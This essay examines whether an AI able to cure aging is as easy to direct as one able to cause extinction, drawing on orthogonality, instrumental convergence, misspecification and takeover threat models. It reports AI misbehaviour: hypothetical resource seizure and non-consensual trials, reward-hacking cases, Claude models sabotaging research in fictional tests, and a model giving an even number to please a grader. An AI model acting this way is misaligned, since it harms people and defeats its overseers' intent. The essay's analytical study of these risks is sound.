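# Whether an AI Able to Cure Aging Is as Easy to Direct as One Able to Cause Human Extinction

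## The claim, and three meanings of "narrow"

Aging is the gradual loss of bodily function that makes people more likely to die with each decade they live. No treatment stops it. Some researchers expect that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human scientist could find one, and several of them also think such a system could cause human extinction, whether or not anyone wanted it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers both possibilities in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He supposes that a superintelligence (an AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking) could reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.05 to 0.08 percent. The average person would then have about 1,400 years left to live, instead of about 40. If launching the system has probability x of killing everyone immediately,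 it still lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom's calculation is about which risks are worth taking. It does not give a value for x, which depends a good deal on how hard the system would be to direct. A common argument is that people who fear extinction have missed something about that difficulty.

The strongest form of the argument starts from the premise that the same abilities can serve good or harmful ends. To kill every human being, an AI would need a deep command of biology and engineering, and it would have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it. A system that could do that could presumably do great things in medicine too. Extinction is also a very specific outcome, so if "cure aging" is hard to aim at, "kill everyone" ought to be hard to aim at as well. Nearly all the people who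 will direct the AI want the cure. Anyone who believes that AI could end humanity should therefore find it at least as easy to believe that people could direct the same AI to cure aging.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known of those who expect extinction, would accept much of the part about ability. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found, he writes that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because whatever works for red cars works for blue. He means this as a warning that the skills people want in an AI come with skills they don't want. But if skill at medicine carries over to killing, it seems that some of the skill needed for killing should also carry over to medicine.

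The claim conflates two questions. The first is whether people could point an AI at a cure as easily as they could point it at deliberate mass killing. The second is whether a safe cure is still as likely as extinction if people aim at the cure but get the goal slightly wrong. A person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, and this is roughly where Yudkowsky's position on what is possible in principle leaves him.

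### What the orthogonality thesis supports

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. When a driver on the way to the sea stops for fuel, being at the sea is the final goal and getting fuel is an instrumental one. Some writers prefer "terminal" to "final", and *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses that word. Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it keeps choosing actions it predicts will bring that thing about.

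In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent system might have human welfare as its final goal, or only counting the grains of sand on a beach.

Yudkowsky defends a stronger version in *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. He argues that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake therefore need not be twisted or defective, or any worse at making them than people working for pay. The same argument applies if the goal is curing aging or causing human extinction. As far as intelligence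 is concerned, then, the answer about aim is yes, because neither goal is unnatural for a capable mind to have.

That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal is easy in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. He thinks it is probably easier to build one that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Yudkowsky likewise allows that particular designs suit some goals and not others. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can only be set up to care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Making such an agent care about diamonds out in the world would be hard, and making it care about a patient's cells would presumably be just as hard.

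Readers still often take the thesis as a claim about likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. On a reworded question, 10 of 13 chose answers about bare possibility. The post objects that arguing for possibility shows almost nothing about how probable a hostile AI is, and this seems right. Developers strongly want to avoid wiping out the world, and that may or may not outweigh the technical difficulty.

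*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis more thoroughly. It argues that intelligence evolved in organisms that had to survive and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so separating intelligence from values is artificial. This might be a good reason to expect that real systems will not have arbitrary goals, but it is less clearly a reason to expect them to have the goals people want. If an intelligence came with its own values, those values could make it easier or harder to direct toward a cure.

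### Harm that nobody aims at

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. His list includes staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to drivers headed for a hundred different towns who all stop for fuel. An agent that wants only digits of pi has a use for more computers and a reason to remove anything that might switch it off. Even without hating humans, it has reason to remove them, because they might switch it off and are made of matter it could use.

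This adds a third case to the two that the claim compares.

| Case | What the system ends up pursuing | What people must get right | What follows from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cure | A cure for aging, by means that leave people unharmed | Stating the goal and getting the system to hold it | Such an agent is possible |
| Intended harm | Extinction, because somebody chose it | Stating the goal and getting the system to hold it | Such an agent is possible |
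| Unintended harm | Something else, with extinction as a means or a side effect | Nothing | Such an agent is possible; its likelihood remains open |

The claim is most convincing when it compares an intended cure with intended harm, because both require someone to direct the AI to a specific outcome. It may not hold for the worry about near misses, where the harm is unintended. If instrumental convergence is strong enough, a developer who tries to cure aging and fails could cause extinction, whereas someone who tries to cause extinction and fails would almost never cure aging by accident.

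The argument depends on that "if". AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes, as a step in the standard argument for extinction risk, the claim that useful goals short of extinction-level bad appear hard to find, and then looks for holes in the argument. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone has established convergence in the form the argument needs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that the general claim still lacks a satisfactory formal statement, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds the leading defences too weak. The orthogonality thesis allows for both an agent that pursues a cure safely and one that kills everyone in pursuing it, but it has no bearing on which of them a given training method would produce.

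### Three things that "narrow" can mean

People on both sides describe a cure for aging as narrow, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

A narrow target is a set of acceptable outcomes that is small compared with all the outcomes that could result. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the word in this sense, and the target is an AI that cares about people in the right way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might give everyone the same best day over and over forever. They do not expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close could probably get the rest, but they use it to show that a nearly right goal can have a terrible result. Their other examples start from an AI that cares a little about "free people getting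 what they want" and grants every wish without safeguards, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.

A goal is limited if a bounded result, reached with bounded time and resources, would fully satisfy it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives nearly this definition and contrasts limited goals with "make as many paperclips as possible", which covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time. Such a goal is open-ended, meaning that more time, resources or certainty would always serve it better.

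A narrow system is an AI whose abilities stay within one field, whatever its goal. Yudkowsky is one of the people most opposed to building superintelligence, but in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* he recommends using this kind of AI to speed up biomedical research, including work on the diseases of aging, without building a general superintelligence.

These properties can occur separately. A general superintelligence could have the limited goal of designing one drug by Friday. A program that can only design molecules could have an open-ended goal, such as ever tighter binding to some protein, and be fairly harmless because of its limited abilities. A limited goal can still be a narrow target if most of the ways to complete it would hurt somebody. Calling the cure "narrow" in one sense therefore does not show that it is narrow in another, and the meaning can shift from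 reassuring to alarming, or back, during an argument without anyone noticing.

"Cure aging" could describe a limited goal or an open-ended one. Developers could ask the system to design, within five years and on a fixed budget, a treatment that lowers the yearly death rate of 70-year-old volunteers in one trial to that of healthy 20-year-olds. Once the trial succeeded, the job would be over. Or they could ask the system to prevent as many deaths from aging as possible, for as long as possible. More hospitals, more energy, and more control over what people eat and do would always help with that, and the system would always have a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it off. Even the limited request needs care because, as Bostrom points out, an agent told to make just 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check its count again and again.

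### How safe the cure would have to be

Yudkowsky's standard for success is much lower than perfect values in the AI that produces the cure. If success required perfect values, the claim would be in serious trouble. In the MIRI essay, he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities across practically all fields) that carries out one "pivotal" feat of superhuman engineering with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty is in getting the risk that everybody dies below near-certainty, and that reducing it to under 5 percent would then take only slightly more effort. He counts any outcome with survivors as a solution.

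In the essay, a "pivotal" act is one that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's stock example, which he does not actually recommend, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. He would reject even a perfectly safe cure for aging as an answer to his problem, because another developer could still cause the catastrophe six months later. That may be a good reason not to stop at a cure, but it does not affect whether a cure is harder to get from a given system than an extinction. His other standard reply to proposals for safe, modest uses of AI is that the task itself may require thinking so powerful that the system is dangerous unless its builders have actively made it safe. This reply is relevant to the comparison. A fair comparison therefore uses his tolerance for risk without requiring the task to be pivotal.

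It also requires far less than perfect values. An AI with perfect values would want exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and people could leave the future to it without being able to correct it. Yudkowsky thinks trying to build such an AI on the first attempt is hopeless. The alternative is a corrigible AI, which does its work and lets people correct it or shut it down, even though it does not share all human values. He expects this to fail too with present methods, but considers it less hopeless.

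*Task AGI*, an Alignment Forum page on AI that carries out limited orders, explains part of the difference. Describing a cure for cancer that kills no patients and has no other bad side effects (changes a plan causes that its goal does not mention) would be difficult, but might well be simpler than describing everything people value. The page calls this a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

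The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks the step is bigger than that. An AI that follows instructions safely mainly has to turn down chances to go rogue, such as by resisting shutdown or seizing control. It can do so without sharing anyone's picture of the ideal future, and its other motives could be quite strange. He compares it to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for much real use even though doctored pictures can fool them in ways that would never fool a person. Carlsmith still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on this when the AI is smarter than people.

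A defender of the claim is therefore right that nobody has to solve ethics to get a cure for aging, but Yudkowsky already agrees with that. He denies that present methods can meet even this lower standard. Testing his denial requires comparing the abilities needed to cure aging with those needed to cause extinction, then examining how the goal would be stated and instilled, and what means it would give a system reason to use. It also requires considering the possible remedies, which are limiting the goal or limiting the system, and the evidence of what AI agents do when people give them limited tasks.

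## What abilities a cure and an extinction would each require

A cure for aging has to meet many conditions at once, and missing any one of them could make it fail. Researchers would need to know which changes in the body make older people more likely to die, and they would need a treatment that stops or reverses those changes. The treatment would have to work in people with different genes and existing illnesses, without causing a new harm that only shows up ten years later.

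Causing extinction seems to require less than curing aging. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong forum post about why ambitious plans tend to be dangerous, argues that "kill everyone" should be easy because it can happen in so many ways. Humans can live only within a certain range of temperatures and pressures, and they need breathable air and digestible food. Most conceivable states of the Earth's surface don't meet these conditions, and any of those would cause extinction.

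An outcome that needs several things to go right can be less likely than one that can happen in several ways, even if each of those ways is improbable. As a toy example, suppose a cure needs five independent things to go right, each with a 70 percent chance. The chance that all five go right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If another outcome can happen in ten independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

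The many ways to cause extinction are not strong evidence that it is easier to achieve than a cure. Each way is itself a chain of steps that all have to succeed. The ways are probably not independent, since whatever protects some people from one disaster may protect them from several others. A cure can also come about in more than one way, because chemists can try thousands of compounds and need only one that works. More basically, the number of possible outcomes does not measure the effort needed to reach them. Flattening a mountain takes a great deal of work, even though most arrangements of its rock are not a mountain.

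When effort comes into it, the comparison looks more mixed.

| | Cure for aging | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Must be rare or mild | Make no difference |
| Partial success | Still valuable, even if the treatment helps only half of patients | Leaves survivors, so it is not extinction |
| Failed attempts | Researchers learn from them and try again | Warn people, who can then defend themselves |
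| Other people | Mostly want it to succeed | Would nearly all try to stop it |

Roughly speaking, curing aging takes more precision than causing extinction, but less power over people who resist. Even unintended extinction requires that power, because a system that destroys what people need to live as a side effect of some enormous project must be strong enough that they can't stop the project. An AI could have enough precision but too little power, or the reverse, so being able to end humanity doesn't strictly imply being able to cure aging, or vice versa.

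### What holds back a cure

People who run AI companies tend to expect enough intelligence to deliver cures quickly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told investors in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. *Drug Giant's CEO Cools the Enthusiasm* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, reports that Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, says AI won't cure cancer within a decade and that scientists understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the body.

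Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, explains the reasons for doubt in more detail in her essay *AI vs Cancer* (2026) and in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology. She argues that data, biology itself and clinical trials hold cures back more than any shortage of intelligence does. She talks about cancer, but most of her argument applies at least as well to aging, which is slower and involves the whole body.

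Her historical evidence includes the fact that medicine already has more scientists than it has laboratory space and money for their experiments. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments reaching patients has stayed about flat. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) makes a similar point using "Eroom's law", the observation that new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools became far more powerful. This evidence is suggestive, but growth in the number of papers is a poor stand-in for a mind much better than any scientist's, because doubling the number of papers doesn't make anyone twice as good at choosing the next experiment.

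Javorsky's argument about biology seems stronger. Mathematicians and physicists know the basic rules of their subjects, so an AI can reason from those rules for a long time without observing anything new. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for the human body. Simulating the body from physics instead is not feasible because, according to Javorsky, even GPUs covering the whole Earth could not simulate one minute of one person's biology.

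An AI would therefore have to learn from measurements, and the right measurements often don't exist. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from examples that biologists had collected by hand over decades. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* contrasts this with the situation of a doctor who wants to know why a tumor has stopped responding to a drug. The doctor can take a sample, but measuring what is in a cell kills it, so nobody can follow the same cells as they change. Tests on animals give faster answers, but those answers are often misleading. Javorsky says that more than 90 percent of the treatments that work against cancer in mice do nothing useful in people.

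A cure would also have to be tested in trials. Testing a Covid vaccine was quick partly because symptoms appear 7 to 10 days after exposure. For cancer or Alzheimer's, researchers usually have to follow people for five or six years. More intelligence doesn't supply more patients or make those years pass faster. Teslo estimates that trials currently take about seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug, and adds that they produce the human data that better models would need. Treatments for aging are especially hard to test. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of how long primates live.

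Even if nearly all of this is true, a far more capable AI might shorten the steps. A Semafor technology newsletter describes laboratories where AI would plan experiments, machines would run them around the clock, and the AI would use the results to plan the next round. Better drug candidates would also mean fewer failed trials. *Must AI cure cancer?*, published in Faster, Please!, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which roughly 100 candidates developed with AI had an overall success rate of about 10 percent, compared with about 6 percent historically. At those rates, a company would have to test about 10 candidates for each success instead of about 17, and the systems behind that improvement were much weaker than a superintelligence.

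Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* also discusses whether trials might become a formality if a drug were almost certain to work. It presents this as doubtful, because a better drug does not by itself speed up recruiting 1,000 patients at 10 sites or satisfying unclear regulations.

The size of the effect might make an aging treatment much faster to test, though. In a rich country, about 2 percent of 70-year-olds die in a given year. If a treatment gave them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, a trial with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated volunteers would see about 20 deaths in the untreated group in its first year, and probably one or none in the treated group. Researchers would notice that difference well before five years had passed. They would need much longer to find out whether the benefit lasts, or whether the treatment does some harm after 15 years.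 Biomarkers (measurements, such as the level of a protein, that stand in for later health) could shorten this wait too. But as Transformer points out, the data for training AI to validate biomarkers would have to come from human trials, which have not yet sped up.

So a very capable AI could probably remove much of the waste and some of the waiting. But the same obstacles may also apply to harm. If intelligence isn't the main bottleneck to changing the physical world, it may not be the main bottleneck to destroying it either. Anyone who uses Javorsky's argument against the promise of cures, and then assumes that a superintelligence could kill everybody within weeks, needs to explain the difference. A partial explanation is that an AI indifferent to people would need neither their consent nor any evidence of safety. But it would still need accurate knowledge of the world and physical equipment,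 and it would have to get these without provoking a response it couldn't survive.

### Ngo's ladder of tasks

Even if a cure and an extinction call for somewhat different abilities, it could be that any system good enough at one is good enough at the other. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky at length on this subject, challenges that idea in the LessWrong comments. The post he is answering takes curing cancer as its example of a hard task, and argues that most plans that would work involve gaining power in ways people would object to. Ngo suggests replacing "cure cancer" throughout with each of the following:

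- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to have the aims people want)
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for each task, but Ngo thinks it clearly fails for chess and very likely fails for the poem, and he guesses that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He is prepared to concede it for the galaxy, but asks why curing cancer should be grouped with the galaxy rather than with chess. People need a lot of agency to cure cancer, meaning that they have to form their own plans and pursue them in the world. But people are badly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why chess programs beat them so easily, and perhaps a much less agentic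 system could also beat them at curing cancer.

One commenter replies that a task's safety mostly depends on its difficulty and on how much contact with the outside world it involves. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but involves almost no such contact, so a safe system could probably do it. Founding a billion-dollar company is difficult and involves constant contact with the world, so it probably takes a dangerous system. Ngo finds this sensible but questions where the commenter draws the line, asking why the danger shouldn't begin only with AIs that can do tasks two or ten times as tricky. Nobody in the exchange has a way to measure where the danger begins. The commenter's two criteria also don't obviously settle the case of a cure, because designing a molecule involves fairly little contact with the world, while running a trial involves much more.

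Others object that even chess is unsafe if the player is powerful enough. An extremely strong optimizer that cared only about beating the grandmaster might collect computers to make sure of its moves, protect its servers from anyone trying to switch it off, or interfere with its opponent's ability to play. Ngo agrees, and says his disagreement with them lies elsewhere. A highly intelligent and highly agentic AI would probably do undesirable things when given almost any task, so its behavior is little evidence of what a particular task requires. He asks instead what the first AI able to do the task will be like. If the first system able to find a cure is not very agentic, people can use it to get the cure, regardless of what a far stronger system would have done with the same request.

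He does not expect this system to be narrow by the standards of 2022-era AI, since groundbreaking science would require broad abilities. He hopes that it will have a "comparative disadvantage" at taking over the world, meaning that it will be much worse at that than at science. Suppose that a cure requires scientific ability C, a successful takeover requires takeover ability T, and a system's takeover ability is always a fraction k of its scientific ability. The first system able to find the cure then has takeover ability kC, and it is too weak to take over if kC is less than T. If C is 10, T is 8 and k is one half, that system has a takeover ability of 5, which is too low to take over. If developers kept improving it, it would become able to take over when its scientific ability reached T/k, or 16.

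This simplification shows what the disagreement is about, although real abilities aren't single numbers and k could rise as systems improve. Yudkowsky considers intelligence and agency to be very strongly linked, which implies a high k. Ngo is less sure. Evolution selected humans strongly for agency, so he expects that something much less agentic could beat them at a range of intellectual tasks. He accepts that at some point systems become so general that they could take over easily, even though that isn't what they are best at. He doesn't discuss the time needed to test a cure. If testing takes years, developers might pass the danger point before trials of a drug from the earlier, safer system had finished.

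Ngo illustrates comparative advantage with evolution. Humans took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is general but better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. A commenter objects that people may have been less interested in the hypothesis than in building civilizations. A fairer test would compare histories in which humanity mainly sought the proof with histories in which it mainly sought conquest, and see which goal it achieved sooner. The objection seems right, and it weakens the example but does not refute Ngo's general point.

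A more direct objection is that any AI capable of a sufficiently hard task will also be able to think of strategies that involve betraying its makers. The commenter who raises it gives the example of a company that has to build a real product and beat established competitors. Realizing that one could outwit people in general isn't a very big step from working out how to outwit competitors. But the commenter admits that an AI might realize this and still be too weak to win, which is the situation Ngo hopes for.

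Another person offers the rule of thumb that an AI somebody could deliberately use to take over the world is highly likely to take over without anyone intending it. If true, this would nearly erase the difference between intended and unintended harm. But the rule needs a further premise about what the AI would want, because ability alone doesn't provide a motive.

Ngo also says that solving alignment is clearly much harder than chess, but that it seems to be an open question whether it is harder than "kill everyone". Even if it is, he says, a second open question is how much advantage people get from doing their best to point the system at alignment and not at killing. The reply that killing everyone should be easy, because people can live only in certain conditions, addresses only the first question. The second may well matter more for a cure. A harder task can still be the more likely result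 if thousands of skilled people spend years working toward it and almost nobody works toward the easier one.

One of the commenters most doubtful about getting safe plans from a powerful AI makes an exception for curing cancer. The commenter thinks most ambitious plans need a reasoner in charge while they are under way, because nobody can write down in advance how to respond to every surprising result, and that people then have to align that reasoner. But the commenter isn't sure that curing cancer requires one, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough. Javorsky would presumably answer that trial and error in human patients is never fast. If she is right, the easiest safe route to a cure depends on the part of medicine that is hardest to speed up.

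### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

One task on Ngo's list, solving the Riemann hypothesis, has since provided some evidence. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was long a stock example of a harmless goal with terrible consequences. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with suggesting that a program designed to solve it might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In the version in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI converts the whole solar system.

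On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

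Claude did not take over the Earth's resources to do this, so Ngo guessed correctly about the first system able to do the task. The result also counts against a prediction from one of his critics in the same discussion, who expected a general AI to gather resources before attacking such problems directly. But the critic allowed that an agent with enough resources and a visible path to the solution would just solve the problem. That may be what happened here, since Anthropic had already gathered the money and computers and let Claude use them. The proof therefore shows that an AI can do a hard intellectual task without seizing resources for itself, but not that resources were unimportant.

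The November result is much weaker evidence about systems that could take over the Earth, since Claude could not have done so. Minsky's example was about an agent with vastly more power than its makers and no reason to hold back. A stronger system would find the same proof with less effort, so it would have less need for extra computers. But it could also get them more easily, and it might still want more if it cared about being completely certain. The November result doesn't show which effect would be larger.

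Curing aging is a different sort of task from proving a theorem, even for a system of the same strength. Lean allowed mathematicians to accept a proof far too long for anyone to read, without trusting Claude or understanding its reasoning. An incorrect step would have failed the check and hurt nobody. Medicine has no such checker, so a treatment that looks right on a computer has to be tried in a person before anybody knows whether it works. The system also can't work only in a formal language if it has to order materials, direct laboratories and persuade people to join trials. Some of those activities would give it practice at dealing with people and acquiring resources, which might raise k.

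The proof is also consistent with Javorsky's view. In her interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she says that AI could greatly accelerate mathematics because mathematicians know its rules. If she is right, we should expect AI to solve famous mathematical problems well before it cures a complex disease, and events so far have fit that order.

### Harm from people who direct the system well

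Ngo's test is about AIs that might escape human direction. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is more worried about systems that people direct successfully. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that a deep understanding of reality can inherently be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without making the weapons possible. Yudkowsky's remark about red and blue cars makes a similar point about an AI's skills, but Nielsen applies it to what the AI discovers. An AI that understood the body well enough to keep it healthy for centuries would also understand a great deal about how the body fails.

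Nielsen thinks that aligning an AI to help with the medicine and refuse to help with the harm works for a single system but fails as more groups acquire one. Somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and national militaries or open-source developers may decide very differently from companies that sell consumer products. Developers can reuse the techniques behind a safe model to build a less safe one, and removing a model's safeguards may cost very little. Nielsen also thinks "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal that the world defines, whereas the boundaries on an aligned system depend on a shifting social consensus.

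The danger depends on whether there is some technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Nielsen draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" that such a technology may exist, though no one has found one so far. If none exists, a person who wanted to cause extinction would need a large organization, which governments would have a fair chance of noticing. If one does exist, good intentions among nearly all users would not be enough. If a billion people had access to a superintelligence and only one in ten million wanted to use it to end the world, that would still be 100 people.

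Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society has dealt with dangerous technologies before, mostly by permitting innovation and responding to problems as they arise, and that this time defenders would have superintelligence to help them too. He expects this approach to work well in the short term but doubts that it will over a longer period, because AI could produce new dangers faster than institutions adapt, and because defending against a technology may be harder than attacking with it. The doubt is reasonable, but much depends on whether attack would generally have the advantage, and he doesn't show that it would.

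Nielsen grants that people could direct a superintelligence to cure aging and get what they wanted. But one user's success in curing aging would not prevent another from using the AI to cause a catastrophe. Making the AI easier to direct could even increase this danger if developers offered it to everyone. Patients need only the treatment, so a laboratory could release that and keep the system to itself. This would remove most of the danger from harmful users as long as nobody stole the system or built another like it.

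## Stating the goal and training a system to hold it

Stuart Russell gives a medical version of Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumor, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find a cure. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses the passage in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* as a case of misspecification, a gap between the goal or reward as written and what the people who wrote it want. In Russell's story, people asked for a fast cure without saying that it must not hurt anyone.

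The same thing could happen with aging. Suppose a system chooses among three plans based only on which one produces a cure soonest. The careful plan uses ordinary trials with volunteers and takes 12 years. The diversion plan moves most of the world's laboratories and research nurses from other diseases to aging and takes 8 years. The secret plan gives untested drugs to 10 million people without asking them and takes 2 years, so the system chooses it.

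The goal could include a penalty of w years for every million unwilling subjects. The score is then the number of years plus w times the number of unwilling subjects in millions.

| Plan | Years | Unwilling subjects | Score with no penalty | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | None | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Diversion | 8 | None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Secret | 2 | 10 million | 2 | 7 | 22 |

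A penalty of half a year is too small, because the secret plan then scores 7 and still beats the diversion plan's 8. The secret plan loses to it only if 2 + 10w is greater than 8, so w must be above 0.6. A flat ban on unwilling subjects would avoid the need to choose a number, but neither a ban nor a penalty helps with a harm that nobody listed. Suppose the diversion plan leaves so few nurses and laboratories for infectious diseases that 3 million people die. The score doesn't count those deaths, so the diversion plan wins when w = 2. Adding 2 years per million deaths would raise its score to 14, and the careful plan would win with 12. But the system might then find a fourth plan, which takes 3 years and pressures 10 million poor people into signing consent forms. If the drugs injure these people without killing them, this plan wins with a score of 3.

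People could check three plans by hand, but a powerful system would search through millions, and an unusually fast plan is more likely than a typical one to violate a requirement that nobody thought to state. The better the system is at searching, the more complete the list of requirements has to be. Thorstad mentions small versions of this problem that researchers have already seen. One team rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another team wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the red brick's height, so it stood the red brick on end.

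Extinction would take a much shorter list of requirements to specify than a cure for aging. The number of people still alive describes that goal almost completely, and no side effect would spoil it. If developers had to write goals as formulas, the cure would clearly be harder to state.

### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

Thorstad doubts that developers will have to give goals to advanced systems in this way. He accepts that a simple, hard-coded instruction could go badly wrong, but cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models (AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text) understand morality well and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible.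 It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors to speed up the research, GPT-4o rejected the idea and wrote that its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently".

This is a good reply to the problem of the incomplete list. A system that took "cure aging" the way people mean it would reject the secret plan and the diversion plan even if nobody had specified a penalty for the harm. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models presumably understand such requests at least as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues scored a range of models on realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. The scores of OpenAI's models rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although corrigibility remained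 a relative weakness of recent models.

However, a system can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfill it. A con artist often understands very well what a victim wants. A superintelligence running secret trials would know that people would be horrified, and would need to know this to keep the trials secret. Whether that knowledge stops the system depends on the goal it is pursuing. Adding "do it in the way I mean" doesn't solve this, because the system could understand and disregard that instruction too.

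Before language models, people who made this argument also worried that programmers would give a system its goal before it could understand what they meant. By the time the system could see that the goal was mistaken, it would already be pursuing it and would have no reason to replace it. Language models have partly reversed that order, since they learn what people mean by "cure" and "consent" before developers have finished shaping their behavior. Developers can therefore try to direct a system toward a concept it already has. This makes their job easier, but they still have to get the system to act on that concept rather than on one of the thousands of others it has learned.

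Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o can't show whether they have succeeded, because a system that cared about the patients and one that only knew the right answer would both have refused. Better evidence comes from cases where doing what people intend conflicts with something else that might be driving the system's behavior.

One such case is a change from talking to acting. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they had tools and could take actions. Nearly all of the models' training against harmful behavior had been ordinary chat. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing the name presumably didn't change how well the model understood that sabotage is wrong, so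 something besides understanding must have affected what it did.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example. A user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, and stray text suggested that the grader, meaning whatever scores the model's answers, would reward even ones. The model understood the request, but it reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

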